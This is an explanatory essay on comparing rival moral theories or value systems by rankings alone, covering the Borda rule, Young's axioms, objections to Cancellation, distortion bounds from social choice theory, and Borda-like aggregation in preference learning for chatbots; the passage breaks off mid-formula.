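# Comparing rival value systems by rankings alone: the Borda rule and other ordinal methods

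## Why compare value systems by rankings alone?

Ranking-only methods are rules for making a decision when several value systems disagree about it. A value system is a moral theory, or any other set of values, that ranks or scores the available options. A ranking-only method uses only each value system's order of the options from best to worst and a weight for how much that system counts. It ignores intensity, meaning how strongly a value system prefers one option to another. These methods come from voting theory, where they are centuries old. Moral philosophers have taken them up more recently and have defended the Borda rule in the most detail. This rule gives each option points for its place in each ranking.

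The problem arises for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know all of the tax's effects, which will leave people alive now worse off and people in the future better off, but they don't know how to weigh one group against the other. The same problem arises for several parties who are each sure of their own values but must decide together what to do with something they share, such as a fund, a piece of land or even the long-run future.

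The uncertain person weights each value system by her credence in it, or her degree of belief that it is correct. Credences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The parties weight each value system by an agreed entitlement, such as each party's stake in the fund. Writers on moral uncertainty use the terms "theories" and "credences", but the arithmetic is the same in both settings.

### Orders, sizes and units

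A value system is ordinal if it only ranks options from better to worse. One can still assign numbers to the options, but only the order of the numbers matters. Applying any strictly increasing transformation, such as changing 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 300, leaves the view they represent unchanged.

An interval-scale value system also gives meaningful ratios of differences. For example, the step from C up to B can be nine times the step from B up to A. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, so if a function v represents the system, kv + c does too, for any positive k and any c. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* uses temperature to explain the standard rules of thumb: researchers should not average readings from an ordinal instrument (a "thermoscope"), while they may average readings on an interval scale but should not infer that one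 place is twice as hot as another.

Two value systems are comparable when there is a fact about how large a difference in one is relative to a difference in the other. For example, the gap between A and B in one system might be three times the gap between C and D in the other. There may be no such fact even if each system has its own interval scale.

### Getting sizes out of lotteries

The usual way to get sizes of difference from a value system that only ranks is to have it rank gambles as well as sure things. This method is due to Frank Ramsey and then to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We adjust the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If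 this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 3/4.

This works only if her ranking of lotteries meets four conditions.

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, she finds one at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
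- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when one mixes each of them with the same chance of some third thing.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries meets these conditions if and only if we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected value is higher. A lottery's expected value is the probability-weighted average of the numbers assigned to its outcomes. These numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

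The construction also applies to ethics. Suppose that, on a form of utilitarianism, saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of saving two others and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. Then the difference in value between saving nobody and saving one person is the same as the difference between saving one and saving two.

The exception for zero and unit causes the trouble later on, because the holiday-maker's preferences don't fix either one. Setting Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would represent them equally well. Suppose a second person has the same order and the same indifference point. For her the three cities might range from bad to quite bad, while for the holiday-maker they range from terrible to wonderful. The two could still rank every lottery the same way, so their rankings can't show for whom the difference between the cities is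 larger.

### The default rule and its failures

Where all the value systems have interval scales and are comparable, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the option with the highest weighted average value. For an option x, multiply its value on each view by that view's weight and add up the results:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

They call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. They argue mainly that people ought to handle factual doubts this way, and that it would be arbitrary to treat moral doubts differently. Someone who wonders whether eating chicken is wrong may not know whether her doubt concerns what chickens can experience or which experiences matter morally. It would be bizarre if her decision depended on finding out which.

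*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014), the doctoral thesis behind much of the book, gives a case where averaging works well. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug, one sick human and two sick chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as human welfare. If chimpanzees don't count, giving the human the whole vial is worth 100, splitting it three ways 99, and giving it all to the chimpanzees 0. If they do count, the figures are 0, 199 and 200. Splitting has the highest average, at 149, compared with 100 for the chimpanzees alone and 50 for the human alone. It falls only one point short of the best option on each view, and choosing anything else looks reckless.

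The calculation requires the sizes of the differences between options within each view, and a common unit for comparing them across views. MacAskill and colleagues offer Kant's ethics as a plausible example of a view that doesn't provide those sizes. It holds that murder is worse than lying and that lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they think it makes no sense to ask, even roughly, whether the first gap is larger than the second. If such a view is given numbers and they are averaged, the result can depend on which numbers were chosen. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3 and beats an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble then wins by 5 to 3.

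It is unclear how many moral views are really like this. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* considers three options: giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school. A merely ordinal view ranks them in that order but cannot express that the third is much worse than the first while the second is only slightly worse. The paper calls this absurd, and suggests that the views people take for ordinal do include sizes of difference, but only rough or incomplete ones. The objection also has some force against the Kantian example. MacAskill and colleagues point out that Kant's ethics violates Continuity, but a view can do that and still have something like sizes of difference. If even the smallest chance of committing murder is worse than lying for certain, then the gap between murder and lying is, in effect, greater than any multiple of the gap between lying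 and doing neither. Purely ordinal views may therefore be rare, which weakens the case for ranking-only methods if it rests on them alone.

The more common complaint is that the views' numbers have no shared unit. The table shows weighted averages for two views from *Moral Uncertainty*, each with a weight of one half, first with the original numbers, then with the second view's numbers divided by 10, and then with them divided by 100. Dividing the numbers doesn't change what the second view values or how much more it values one thing than another.

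| Option | First view | Second view | Average | Average, second view ÷ 10 | Average, second view ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | **5** | **5** |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | **9** | 4.95 |
| C | 0 | 100 | **50** | 5 | 0.5 |

C wins on the original numbers, B wins after division by 10 (with A and C tied for second at 5), and A narrowly wins after division by 100. Without a fact about how the two units compare, the default rule can't pick a winner.

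Utilitarianism and prioritarianism look like a real pair of this kind. Utilitarians count every gain in wellbeing equally, and prioritarians give more weight to gains for the worse off. Prioritarianism can be represented either as utilitarianism with extra concern for the badly off or as utilitarianism with less concern for the well off. Both views hold that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but MacAskill and colleagues show that this agreement doesn't fix a common unit, because the exchange rate depends on which pair of patients is used. Suppose a drug gives Annie or Betty nine more years, and a prioritarian takes the square root of lifetime wellbeing, measured here in years of life. If each has lived 16 years, saving one of them is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian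 ones. If each has lived 64 years, the utilitarian figure is still 9 but the prioritarian one is √73 − √64, about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals roughly 16.5 utilitarian ones.

None of this shows that value systems can never be compared. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* calls the lack of a common unit the "easy" problem, though averaging across views without one would be like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Philosophers have proposed several ways to supply a unit, all contested. MacAskill and colleagues hold that many moral theories are comparable but some are not, and that people with credence in the incomparable ones still have to act.

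### Value systems as voters

Some philosophers thought the breakdown of averaging could not be overcome. MacAskill and colleagues report that John Broome suggested to one of them that the problem was "devastating", and that Derek Parfit described it as "fatal". Edward Gracely concluded in 1996 that one should follow the theory most likely to be right. In their book, MacAskill and colleagues instead let the rule depend on the information available, averaging where that makes sense and elsewhere using a rule that needs less information.

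Voting rules can pick a winner without measuring one voter's enthusiasm against another's. MacAskill and colleagues therefore treat each moral theory as a voter, its ranking of the options as a ballot, and the rule for deciding under moral uncertainty as a voting system. This lets them use results from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many individual inputs into one collective output, which goes back to Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France.

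The case for using rankings in elections may not fully carry over to comparing value systems. In *Social Choice Theory*, List observes that relying on ordinal preferences may be easier to justify when designing a voting method than when judging which outcome is better for people overall. For the second purpose, as Amartya Sen argued, it can be right to use richer information, such as comparable measures of welfare. Rankings are appealing in elections partly because voters can exaggerate how much they care. Someone uncertain between moral theories doesn't face that problem, because she knows what each theory implies. If she uses only rankings, it has to be because the theories' magnitudes are missing or because she cannot compare them across theories. Parties bargaining over a shared fund are much more like voters, since they can also exaggerate how much they care.

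The analogy is imperfect in two further ways. Voters usually count equally, whereas a theory with a credence of 0.7 should count for far more than one with 0.05. Weighted voting rules easily fix this. The version List describes for two options multiplies each vote, +1 or −1, by the voter's weight, and the sign of the total decides. The more serious problem is that social choice theorists generally assume all voters supply the same kind of information, but one person can have credence in a Kantian ranking, in utilitarianism and in prioritarianism. Reducing everything to rankings would make the inputs uniform, but *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* objects that this discards information that matters on the views that have it.

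If value systems have interval scales and lack only a common unit, one can instead impose a unit. Range normalization, which Ted Lockhart proposed, rescales the systems so that their highest scores match and their lowest scores match. Variance normalization, which MacAskill and colleagues favour, rescales them so that their scores have the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Both methods use the sizes of the differences between scores, so neither relies on rankings alone.

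### Choosing one option and dividing a resource

MacAskill and colleagues frame their problem as a choice among options, exactly one of which will happen. For example, the government either taxes carbon or doesn't, and everyone lives with the result. An election for a single office works the same way.

Dividing a resource is a different task from choosing a single option. Suppose three parties with weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent jointly own a fund of $100 million. They could spend the whole fund on one programme, perhaps a compromise that none of them ranks first. Or they could give each party a share to use as it sees fit, in which case they need a list of fractions adding up to 1. They could treat each possible division as an option and rank the divisions, but a ranking shows only that a party prefers $40 million to $30 million, not how much the extra $10 million would matter to it.

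## How does the Borda rule reach a verdict?

The Borda rule turns each value system's ranking into points, multiplies the points by that system's weight and picks the option with the highest total. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, who presented it to the Academy of Sciences in Paris on 16 June 1770, though the Academy didn't publish his memoir until 1784. Nicholas of Cusa had proposed much the same method in 1435.

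Borda criticised elections in which each voter names a single candidate, showing in *On elections by ballot* that the winner can be the candidate most voters like least. In his example, one of 21 electors ranks the candidates A, B, C; seven rank them A, C, B; seven B, C, A; and six C, B, A. A wins with 8 first places, against 7 for B and 6 for C. But the other 13 electors all put A last, so A would lose a two-way contest against either rival by 13 to 8. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third.

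Borda's remedy was to have every elector rank all the candidates. With three candidates, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2 and a last place 1. A then gets 37 points, B 42 and C 47, the reverse of their order by first-place votes.

Borda justified the equal steps between places by arguing that an elector who writes A, B, C gives us no reason to think B's merit is closer to A's than to C's, so the two gaps should count the same. He also argued that because the electors are equals, a given place should be worth the same on every ballot.

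The size of the steps can decide the result. Suppose a first place is worth 1, a last place 0, and a second place some amount s in between. In Borda's example, A scores 8, B scores 7 + 7s and C scores 6 + 14s. All three tie when s is 1/7. Below that the order is A, B, C, and above it the order reverses. Equal steps set s to 1/2. The ballots don't show what s should be, so the choice of 1/2 depends on Borda's argument.

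MacAskill applied the rule to moral uncertainty in a 2016 article in *Mind*, and he and his colleagues based most of a chapter of their book on it. They recommend the rule as the default when every theory a person takes seriously only ranks the options.

### Scores, weights and ties

An option's Borda score on a value system is the number of options the system ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. With three options and no ties, the scores are 2, 0 and −2. With four they are 3, 1, −1 and −3. If bᵢ(x) is option x's score on value system i, and wᵢ is that system's weight, the weighted total is

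B(x) = w₁b₁(x) + w₂b₂(x) + … + wₙbₙ(x)

One option ranks above another overall exactly when its total is higher, so the rule gives a complete ranking as well as a winner.

Many descriptions of the rule count only the options ranked below, which gives 2, 1 and 0 points for three options. Without ties, both versions put the options in the same order, because with m options the score used here is always twice the number ranked below, minus (m − 1).

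The two versions can pick different winners when a value system ranks options as tied. Suppose a value system with a weight of 49 ranks A and B equal first and C last, while another with a weight of 51 ranks them C, A, B. If we count only the options ranked below each option, A gets 49 + 51 = 100 and C gets 2 × 51 = 102, so C wins. The full score also subtracts the options ranked above, so A gets 49 + 0 = 49 and C gets −98 + 102 = 4, and A wins. The simple count hurts A because it gives A no credit for tying with B in the first value system.

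The simple count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, so the total number of points a value system gives depends on its ties. A strict ranking of three options gives three points, but a ranking with two options tied for first gives only two. MacAskill and colleagues object that this would give some value systems more voting power than others on arbitrary grounds. The full score avoids the problem by also subtracting a point for each option ranked above, which makes every value system's scores add up to zero. For any two options, either the higher one gains a point and the lower one loses a point, or they tie and neither score changes. Keeping the simple count but giving each option half a point for every option it ties with would fix the problem equally well.

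Equal totals don't guarantee equal influence. A strict ranking of three options puts 4 points between the best and the worst, while a ranking with two options tied for first gives 1, 1 and −2, a gap of only 3. A value system that is indifferent between all the options has no effect on the result, which seems right, but it is less clear that a single tie should reduce a value system's influence. MacAskill and colleagues say in a footnote that their treatment of ties needs a slight amendment, and they later revise the score again to account for the sizes of options.

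### The Judge case

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the rule with a judge, Julia, who is about to give her verdict in Smith's murder trial. She is very confident that Smith is innocent, but a crowd outside is desperate to see him convicted. If she finds him innocent, the crowd will riot and several people will die. If she calls for a retrial, a later court will find him innocent, and a riot will be much less likely then. If she finds him guilty, everyone will go home peacefully.

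Julia has 35 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks the guilty verdict first, the retrial second and the innocent verdict last. She has 34 per cent credence in a version of common-sense morality that ranks the retrial first, then innocent, then guilty. Her remaining 31 per cent is in a deontological theory, which judges acts by duties and not only by their results. It ranks innocent first, then the retrial, then guilty. There are no ties, so the simple count is enough.

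| Value system | Weight | A: guilty | B: retrial | C: innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Common-sense morality | 34 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Deontological theory | 31 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Weighted total** | | **70** | **134** | **96** |

The retrial wins comfortably. The full scores are −60 for guilty, 68 for the retrial and −8 for innocent, which is the same order.

If Julia followed the theory she thinks most likely, she would convict a man she believes to be innocent. MacAskill and colleagues think this would be a mistake. She thinks a retrial is almost as likely to be the best option as a guilty verdict. She is also certain that a retrial is at least second best, which a rule based only on first places does not take into account.

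The case is good evidence that lower places should count, but it doesn't specifically support Borda's equal steps between places. If a first place is worth 1 point and a second place s points, the guilty verdict gets 35, the retrial 34 + 66s and the innocent verdict 31 + 34s. The retrial wins whenever s is more than 1/66, so almost any points for second place give the same result. MacAskill and colleagues warn that the cases people think of may not be representative, and they put more weight on general principles.

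Under the Borda rule, a value system can have most of the weight and still not get its first choice. Suppose a system with a weight of 60 ranks the options A, B, C and one with a weight of 40 ranks them B, C, A. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, A gets 120 points and B gets 60 + 80 = 140, so B wins. Borda worked out that with m options, a first choice is guaranteed to win only if it has more than (m − 1)/m of the votes, which is over two thirds with three options and over nine tenths with ten. Once there are as many candidates as electors, only unanimity is enough. Borda remarked that this would justify the custom of "a nation of the North" in electing its king. The Academy's summary of the memoir identifies the country as Poland.

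### Adding up head-to-head margins

Comparing the options two at a time gives the same totals. One option's margin over another is the combined weight of the value systems that rank it higher, minus the combined weight of those that rank it lower. In Julia's case, value systems with a combined weight of 65 rank the retrial above the guilty verdict and those with a combined weight of 35 rank it below, so the retrial has a margin of 30.

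| Option | Against guilty | Against retrial | Against innocent | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | – | −30 | −30 | −60 |
| Retrial | +30 | – | +38 | 68 |
| Innocent | +30 | −38 | – | −8 |

An option's Borda score on one value system is the sum of +1 for every option it beats and −1 for every option that beats it. To get its weighted total, we can compute its score on each system and then take the weighted sum across systems, or we can take the weighted sum across systems for each pairwise comparison and then add up the comparisons. Both methods give the same total because the order of addition doesn't matter.

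Borda proved a version of this for three candidates. If a candidate has y first places, x second places and z third places, the 3–2–1 points total 3y + 2x + z. Since y + x + z is the number of electors, E, this equals 2y + x + E. In head-to-head votes, each first place brings the candidate two votes, each second place one and each third place none, for a total of 2y + x. The two totals differ by E for every candidate, so they give the same order. In his example there are 21 electors and the head-to-head totals are 16, 21 and 26, so adding 21 to each gives the earlier 37, 42 and 47.

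Borda thought the pairwise method too awkward with many candidates, since ten of them would need 45 separate votes. In *The French Connection*, Barnett suggests that Borda may have included the method to win over sceptics, because nobody disputes how to decide an election between two candidates.

This reading shows that the rule takes account of how large each margin is, as well as who wins each contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates. C wins every contest, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. B loses to C but beats A by 13 to 8 and D by 21 to 0. B's margins add up to 25 and C's to 13, so B wins under the Borda rule.

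MacAskill and colleagues compare a contest between moral options to a tennis tournament. One player wins every match on a tiebreak, while another loses narrowly to her and beats everyone else easily. They say it isn't obvious which of the two corresponding options should win. The margins can't settle this, because a wide margin shows that more of the weight favours one option, not that any value system favours it strongly.

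### What Young proved

In 1974 H. P. Young gave a more general argument for the rule. He found a short list of conditions that only the Borda rule meets, so anyone who accepts the conditions has to accept the rule. Three of the conditions, neutrality, consistency and cancellation, together rule out every method except the Borda rule, the Borda rule reversed, and a rule under which every option always ties. *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2022) restates and extends his result.

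Neutrality means that the options' names make no difference. If every value system swapped A and B in its ranking, A and B would swap places in the result. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, points out that this gives the status quo no special role. Neutrality rules out, for example, a rule that keeps things as they are unless two thirds of the weight favours a change.

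Consistency applies when two groups of voters merge. If the sets of winners they would choose separately overlap, the merged group must choose exactly the options in both sets. This principle is quite attractive for a morally uncertain person. Suppose Julia would order a retrial if she gave credence only to her consequentialist theories, and also if she gave credence only to her other theories. It would be odd for her to do something else just because she doesn't know which group contains the right theory.

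Every method guaranteed to elect a candidate who wins all the head-to-head contests violates consistency, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Young proved in 1975 that a method satisfies consistency, neutrality, equal treatment of voters and a technical condition called continuity if and only if it is a scoring rule. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking and adds them up. Continuity means that enough copies of one group of voters can always outvote another group. MacAskill and colleagues instead derive scoring rules from the idea that becoming more confident in a theory shouldn't make the result worse by that theory's standards.

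Cancellation then settles how many points each place is worth. It requires all the options to tie if, for every pair, the value systems that prefer the first option have the same total weight as those that prefer the second. Suppose the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A have equal weight. Every pair is evenly split, so all three options must tie. If first, second and third place are worth 1, s and 0 points, A and C get 1 point each and B gets 2s, so they tie only if s is 1/2, which is Borda's spacing. Cancellation therefore rules out ordinary voting, which counts only first places (s = 0), because A and C would beat B. It also rules out giving one point for every place except the last (s = 1), because B would win.

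The last condition, faithfulness, requires that a lone voter's favourite wins. This eliminates the upside-down rule and the rule that ties everything, leaving only the Borda rule.

Young's theorem is about voters who each count once, but it is easy to apply to weights. Julia's credences are equivalent to 100 voters, 35 with the first ranking, 34 with the second and 31 with the third. Multiplying each group by ten wouldn't change the result, so only the proportions matter. Young stated without proof that the same four conditions also single out the rule when voters can rank options equal, and Bubboloni and Gori prove it.

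### The objection to Cancellation

Cancellation is probably the easiest of these conditions to doubt. Suppose there are two equally weighted value systems, and one ranks three options A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. All three options tie under the Borda rule. Many people would choose B as a compromise, because neither value system ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection themselves.

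The problem also arises when the weights are unequal. If two value systems rank any number of options in exactly opposite orders, the system with more weight decides every head-to-head contest, so its favourite wins. With weights of 51 and 49, A gets 102 points, B 100 and C 98. A tiebreaker could choose B when the weights are equal, but any other weights put either A or C ahead of it.

Suppose Julia now rules out common-sense morality and keeps the other two theories in the same proportion, 35 to 31. The guilty verdict gets 70 points, the retrial 66 and the innocent verdict 62, so under the Borda rule she should convict Smith, even though she is still certain that the retrial is at least second best. The change does matter, because she no longer has a reason to think the retrial might be the best option. But the Borda rule now gives the same answer as following the most likely theory, an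 approach MacAskill and colleagues criticised in the original case for ignoring how theories rank the options below first place.

They reply that preferring B is a kind of risk aversion. Choosing A or C means accepting an even chance of the best option or the worst, while B is safely in the middle. They hold that people should be risk-neutral when the theories' values can be averaged, so that a possible gain on one theory makes up for an equally large and equally likely loss on another. They argue that if this is right when theories specify how much better one option is than another, it should also be right when theories only rank the options.

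Risk neutrality doesn't by itself produce a tie. Suppose the two value systems share a unit, with A worth 100 on the first and 0 on the second, and C the other way round. A and C both average 50. A risk-neutral person will choose B if it is worth 90 on each system and reject it if it is worth 10 on each. The three options tie only if B's two values add up to 100. Susan, the doctor deciding how to use her vial of medicine, faced the same opposed rankings, and averaging clearly favoured the middle option, splitting the vial.

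The reply therefore also needs the premise that we should treat the middle option as halfway between the other two. Borda's argument for equal steps supplies this premise. If the value systems say how much better one option is than another, but we don't know those amounts, halfway may be a reasonable guess, since we have no reason to guess higher or lower. But if the value systems only rank the options, the middle option has no exact position between the other two for us to guess.

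In that situation it is hard to see what risk neutrality requires. Someone might give 1 point for first place, 0.7 for second and 0 for last, because she thinks avoiding the worst option matters more than getting the best. B would then win the evenly split case, with 0.7 points against 0.5 each for A and C. Her rule meets all of Young's conditions except cancellation. It also isn't risk-averse about value in the usual sense, because the value systems don't assign amounts of value.

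The pairwise reading gives better support for a tie. The value systems that prefer A to B have the same total weight as those that prefer B to A, and the same is true for B and C and for A and C. If only these comparisons matter, nothing favours B. The case for B depends on the fact that no value system ranks it last. A ranking-only method could use that fact without knowing how large the differences between options are, so the lack of that information doesn't by itself justify Cancellation.

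## How much can be lost by ignoring strength of preference?

MacAskill and colleagues reject the Borda rule for value systems that give sizes of difference, even if the systems share no common unit. They rely on the case tabulated earlier, in which two equally weighted systems score options A, B and C as 10, 9, 0 and as 0, 90, 100. The two rankings are opposites, so all three options tie under the Borda rule. But B scores close to the top on both systems, and once both scales run from 0 to 10, it averages 9 while A and C each average 5.

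B still wins if the two ranges are only roughly equal. If one unit on the second system's scale equals k units on the first's, B has the highest average for any k between 1/90 and 9/10. Equal ranges correspond to k = 1/10. Someone with only a rough idea of how the scales compare could therefore still choose B with some confidence.

MacAskill and colleagues object that the Borda rule misrepresents the value systems here. On the first system, the step from C up to B is nine times as large as the step from B to A, but the rule counts each as one place. Borda's argument for equal steps relied on having no information about their sizes, so it doesn't apply here.

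### A case with no upper limit

In that case the rule only ties the best option with two worse ones. It can also choose an option that is almost worthless. Suppose two value systems split the weight equally. One ranks four options x, b, c, y, and the other ranks them y, b, c, x. Under each, the favourite is worth a great deal and the other options are worth almost nothing.

| Option | Borda scores on the two systems | Average Borda score | Values on the two systems | Average value |
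|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3, −3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 1, 1 | **1** | 0.002, 0.002 | 0.002 |
| c | −1, −1 | −1 | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.001 |
| y | −3, 3 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |

The Borda rule picks b, although x and y are each worth 250 times as much on average. We can make this ratio as large as we like by shrinking the values of b and c towards zero. The rankings stay the same, so b still wins.

b owes its win to tiny differences. If each system were exactly indifferent between its last three options, x and y would average 1 point each and b would average −1. The rule gives the 0.001 by which b beats c the same importance as the 0.998 by which the favourite beats b.

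### Measuring the loss

Computer scientists have a standard measure for losses of this kind, called distortion. *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) considers votes among software agents, which usually assign each candidate an exact utility but submit only a ranking. Many assignments of values can fit the same set of rankings. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total value to the total value of the option the rule chooses, across all rankings and all values that fit them. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option, while a rule with a distortion of 5 may obtain only a fifth of the value available.

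Some loss is unavoidable even with two options. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey of this research by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, describes an electorate in which half the voters prefer a to b and half prefer b to a. The rankings favor neither option, so suppose a wins. The voters who prefer a might be almost indifferent, valuing each option at about 1/2, while the others value b at 1 and a at 0. Then b's average value is about 3/4, three times that of a, but the ballots don't show this difference.

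There is no useful limit on the loss unless the values are restricted, because a single value system could put an astronomical value on its favourite option, and this would be invisible in the rankings. Most of this research assumes unit-sum values, meaning that each system's values are zero or more and add up to 1. Some of it assumes unit-range values, where each system's best option is worth 1 and its worst 0, which is the same as Lockhart's range normalization.

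The Borda rule has unlimited distortion on either assumption, as the case of x, b, c and y illustrates. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved this for unit-sum values. Surprisingly, the distortion of plurality, a much cruder rule that chooses the option with the most weight in first places, is limited. With m options, the winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the weight. Under unit-sum, a system's favourite is worth at least 1/m to it, so the winner's average value is at least 1/m². No option can average more than 1, so the loss is at most a factor of m², or 100 with ten options. Anshelevich and colleagues credit this bound to Caragiannis and Procaccia.

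The figure depends heavily on the normalization. Under unit-range, the winner's backers value it at 1, rather than just at least 1/m, so the same argument limits the loss to a factor of m, or 10 with ten options.

A deterministic rule always picks the same option from the same rankings. Under unit-sum, no such rule can improve on plurality by more than a constant factor. Anshelevich and colleagues sketch the proof, which can be illustrated with ten options. Eight are each ranked first by an eighth of the weight. The other two, p and q, are never ranked first, but half the weight ranks p second and the other half ranks q second.

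- If the rule picks p or q, every value system may have put all its value on its favourite. The chosen option is then worthless.
- If the rule picks one of the eight, its backers may be almost indifferent between all ten options, so it averages only 1/80. Suppose these backers rank p second. The half of the weight that ranks q second may split its value evenly between its favourite and q, so q averages at least 1/4. The loss is at least twentyfold.

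Choosing at random reduces the worst-case loss. A randomised rule uses the rankings to set each option's probability, and its loss is measured by the average value it obtains. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues proved in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that under unit-sum even the best such rule can lose a factor that grows with √m. Suppose there are 100 options, ten of which are each the favourite of a tenth of the weight. Any rule must give at least one of the ten a probability of 1/10 or less. The value systems that favour this option might put all their value on it, while the others are indifferent between all 100 options. The option's average value is then 0.109, while the rule's expected value is at most 0.019, a nearly sixfold loss.

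Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, later found a rule whose loss grows no faster than √m under both normalizations. They also report that a little information about intensity is enough to keep the loss below a fixed factor, however many options there are. Each voter gives values for only a few options, and this number grows only with the square of the logarithm of m.

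A randomised rule will not appeal to everyone who is morally uncertain. For example, it would require Julia, the judge in the murder trial, to draw lots over the verdict.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Taken at face value, these bounds favour plurality over the Borda rule. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see this as a weakness of the standard framework, because social choice theorists widely disregard plurality. A rule with the best guarantee across all possible rankings may still do badly on the rankings someone actually faces.

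Julia's case shows this. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) proved that under unit-sum, the worst case is always one in which each value system divides its value equally among some number of its top options and gives the rest nothing. This makes the worst case for each verdict easy to find.

Under plurality, Julia would convict. In the worst case for that verdict, utilitarianism (weight 35) values all three options almost equally, common-sense morality (34) puts all its value on the retrial, and the deontological theory (31) splits its value between an innocent verdict and the retrial. The retrial then averages about 0.612 and the guilty verdict about 0.117, so the best option is worth 5.2 times as much as the chosen one. In the corresponding worst cases, this ratio is 4.1 for choosing the retrial and 6.0 for choosing the innocent verdict. To limit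 the worst possible loss on these rankings, Julia would therefore order the retrial, as the Borda rule recommends.

The two approaches give different results when the options are x, b, c and y. Choosing x or y risks at most a fivefold loss, while choosing b risks losing nearly everything.

*Beyond the worst case* (2023) points out that distortion measures a rule by its most damaging input, however rare, so it may not explain why some rules work well in practice. Boutilier and colleagues found that several scoring rules, including the Borda rule, had very low average losses on simulated voters and on one real data set. They also proved that the Borda rule does best on average if values follow a particular random pattern. These results are reassuring for elections with many voters whose preferences vary more or less haphazardly, but less so for a handful of moral theories, which may systematically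 give great weight to one option and very little to the rest.

The loss is also smaller when there are limits on how value systems can differ. Many researchers assume that each voter and each option has a position in some space, and that an option is bad for a voter in proportion to the distance between them. On this assumption, Anshelevich and colleagues report, the best deterministic rule never picks an option whose total distance from the voters is more than three times the lowest possible. For every scoring rule, including Borda's, the worst-case ratio still grows with the number of options.

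The assumption is also restrictive. Gölz and colleagues note that if one voter strongly likes both x and y, another voter who strongly likes x must like y too. Moral theories often don't fit this pattern. A utilitarian and a Kantian might both strongly approve of telling the truth in one situation but disagree completely about a profitable lie in another.

### Learning preferences from comparisons

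The Borda rule also appears in the training of artificial intelligence, though nobody deliberately chose it. Chatbot developers often show people two responses at a time, ask which is better, and use the pooled answers to fit a single score to each response. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree and the pooled data don't identify them, the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as Borda scores do.

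Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the loss with a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority need this information to see how they can afford college. Responses about the grant have a higher average value but lose most comparisons, so training makes the chatbot produce fewer of them. They also proved that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, however many it receives. But they warn that a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

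Gölz and colleagues found smaller losses by assuming that people compare options with some randomness. In their model, all values lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here u(x) is the value of x to that person, and β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If β is 5, a person picks the better option 99 per cent of the time when the gap is 1, but only 62 per cent of the time when it is 0.1. How consistently people choose one option over another therefore tells us something about how strongly they prefer it. In the case of x, b, c and y, people would choose almost at random between b, c and the worst option because they value them almost equally, and b would lose its advantage.

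With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

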